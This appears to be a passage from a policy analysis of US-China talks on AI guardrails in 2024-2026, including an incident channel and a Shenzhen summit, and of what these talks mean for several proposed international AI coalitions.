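American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they met again in September 2026. At a summit days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on further meetings and a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

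The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. They met at a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but only the United States and China took part in the AI talks.

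The talks weaken one reason for the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, that middle powers can't count on the superpowers to start. They are a small step towards MIRI's version, in which the United States and China would lead. But an incident channel doesn't limit anyone's training runs, so supporters of the coalition could still argue that the two governments need outside pressure to go further.

Forethought's plan would be weaker if the talks led to a lasting improvement in US-China relations. Allies could demand less in return for helping the United States beat China, and China might be less willing to offend Washington by promising those allies frontier models. For Brookings, by contrast, a US-China agreement that ignored other countries' interests would be another reason to build independent capacity.

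The talks fit Leicht's view that the two great powers will make the main decisions. They also show that the American government will discuss AI risks with a foreign government when it sees an advantage, even though it resists foreign rules. Japan or Singapore might therefore achieve more by offering to help with a particular task, such as investigating an incident that the two sides describe differently, than by demanding a seat at the talks. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked for such help.
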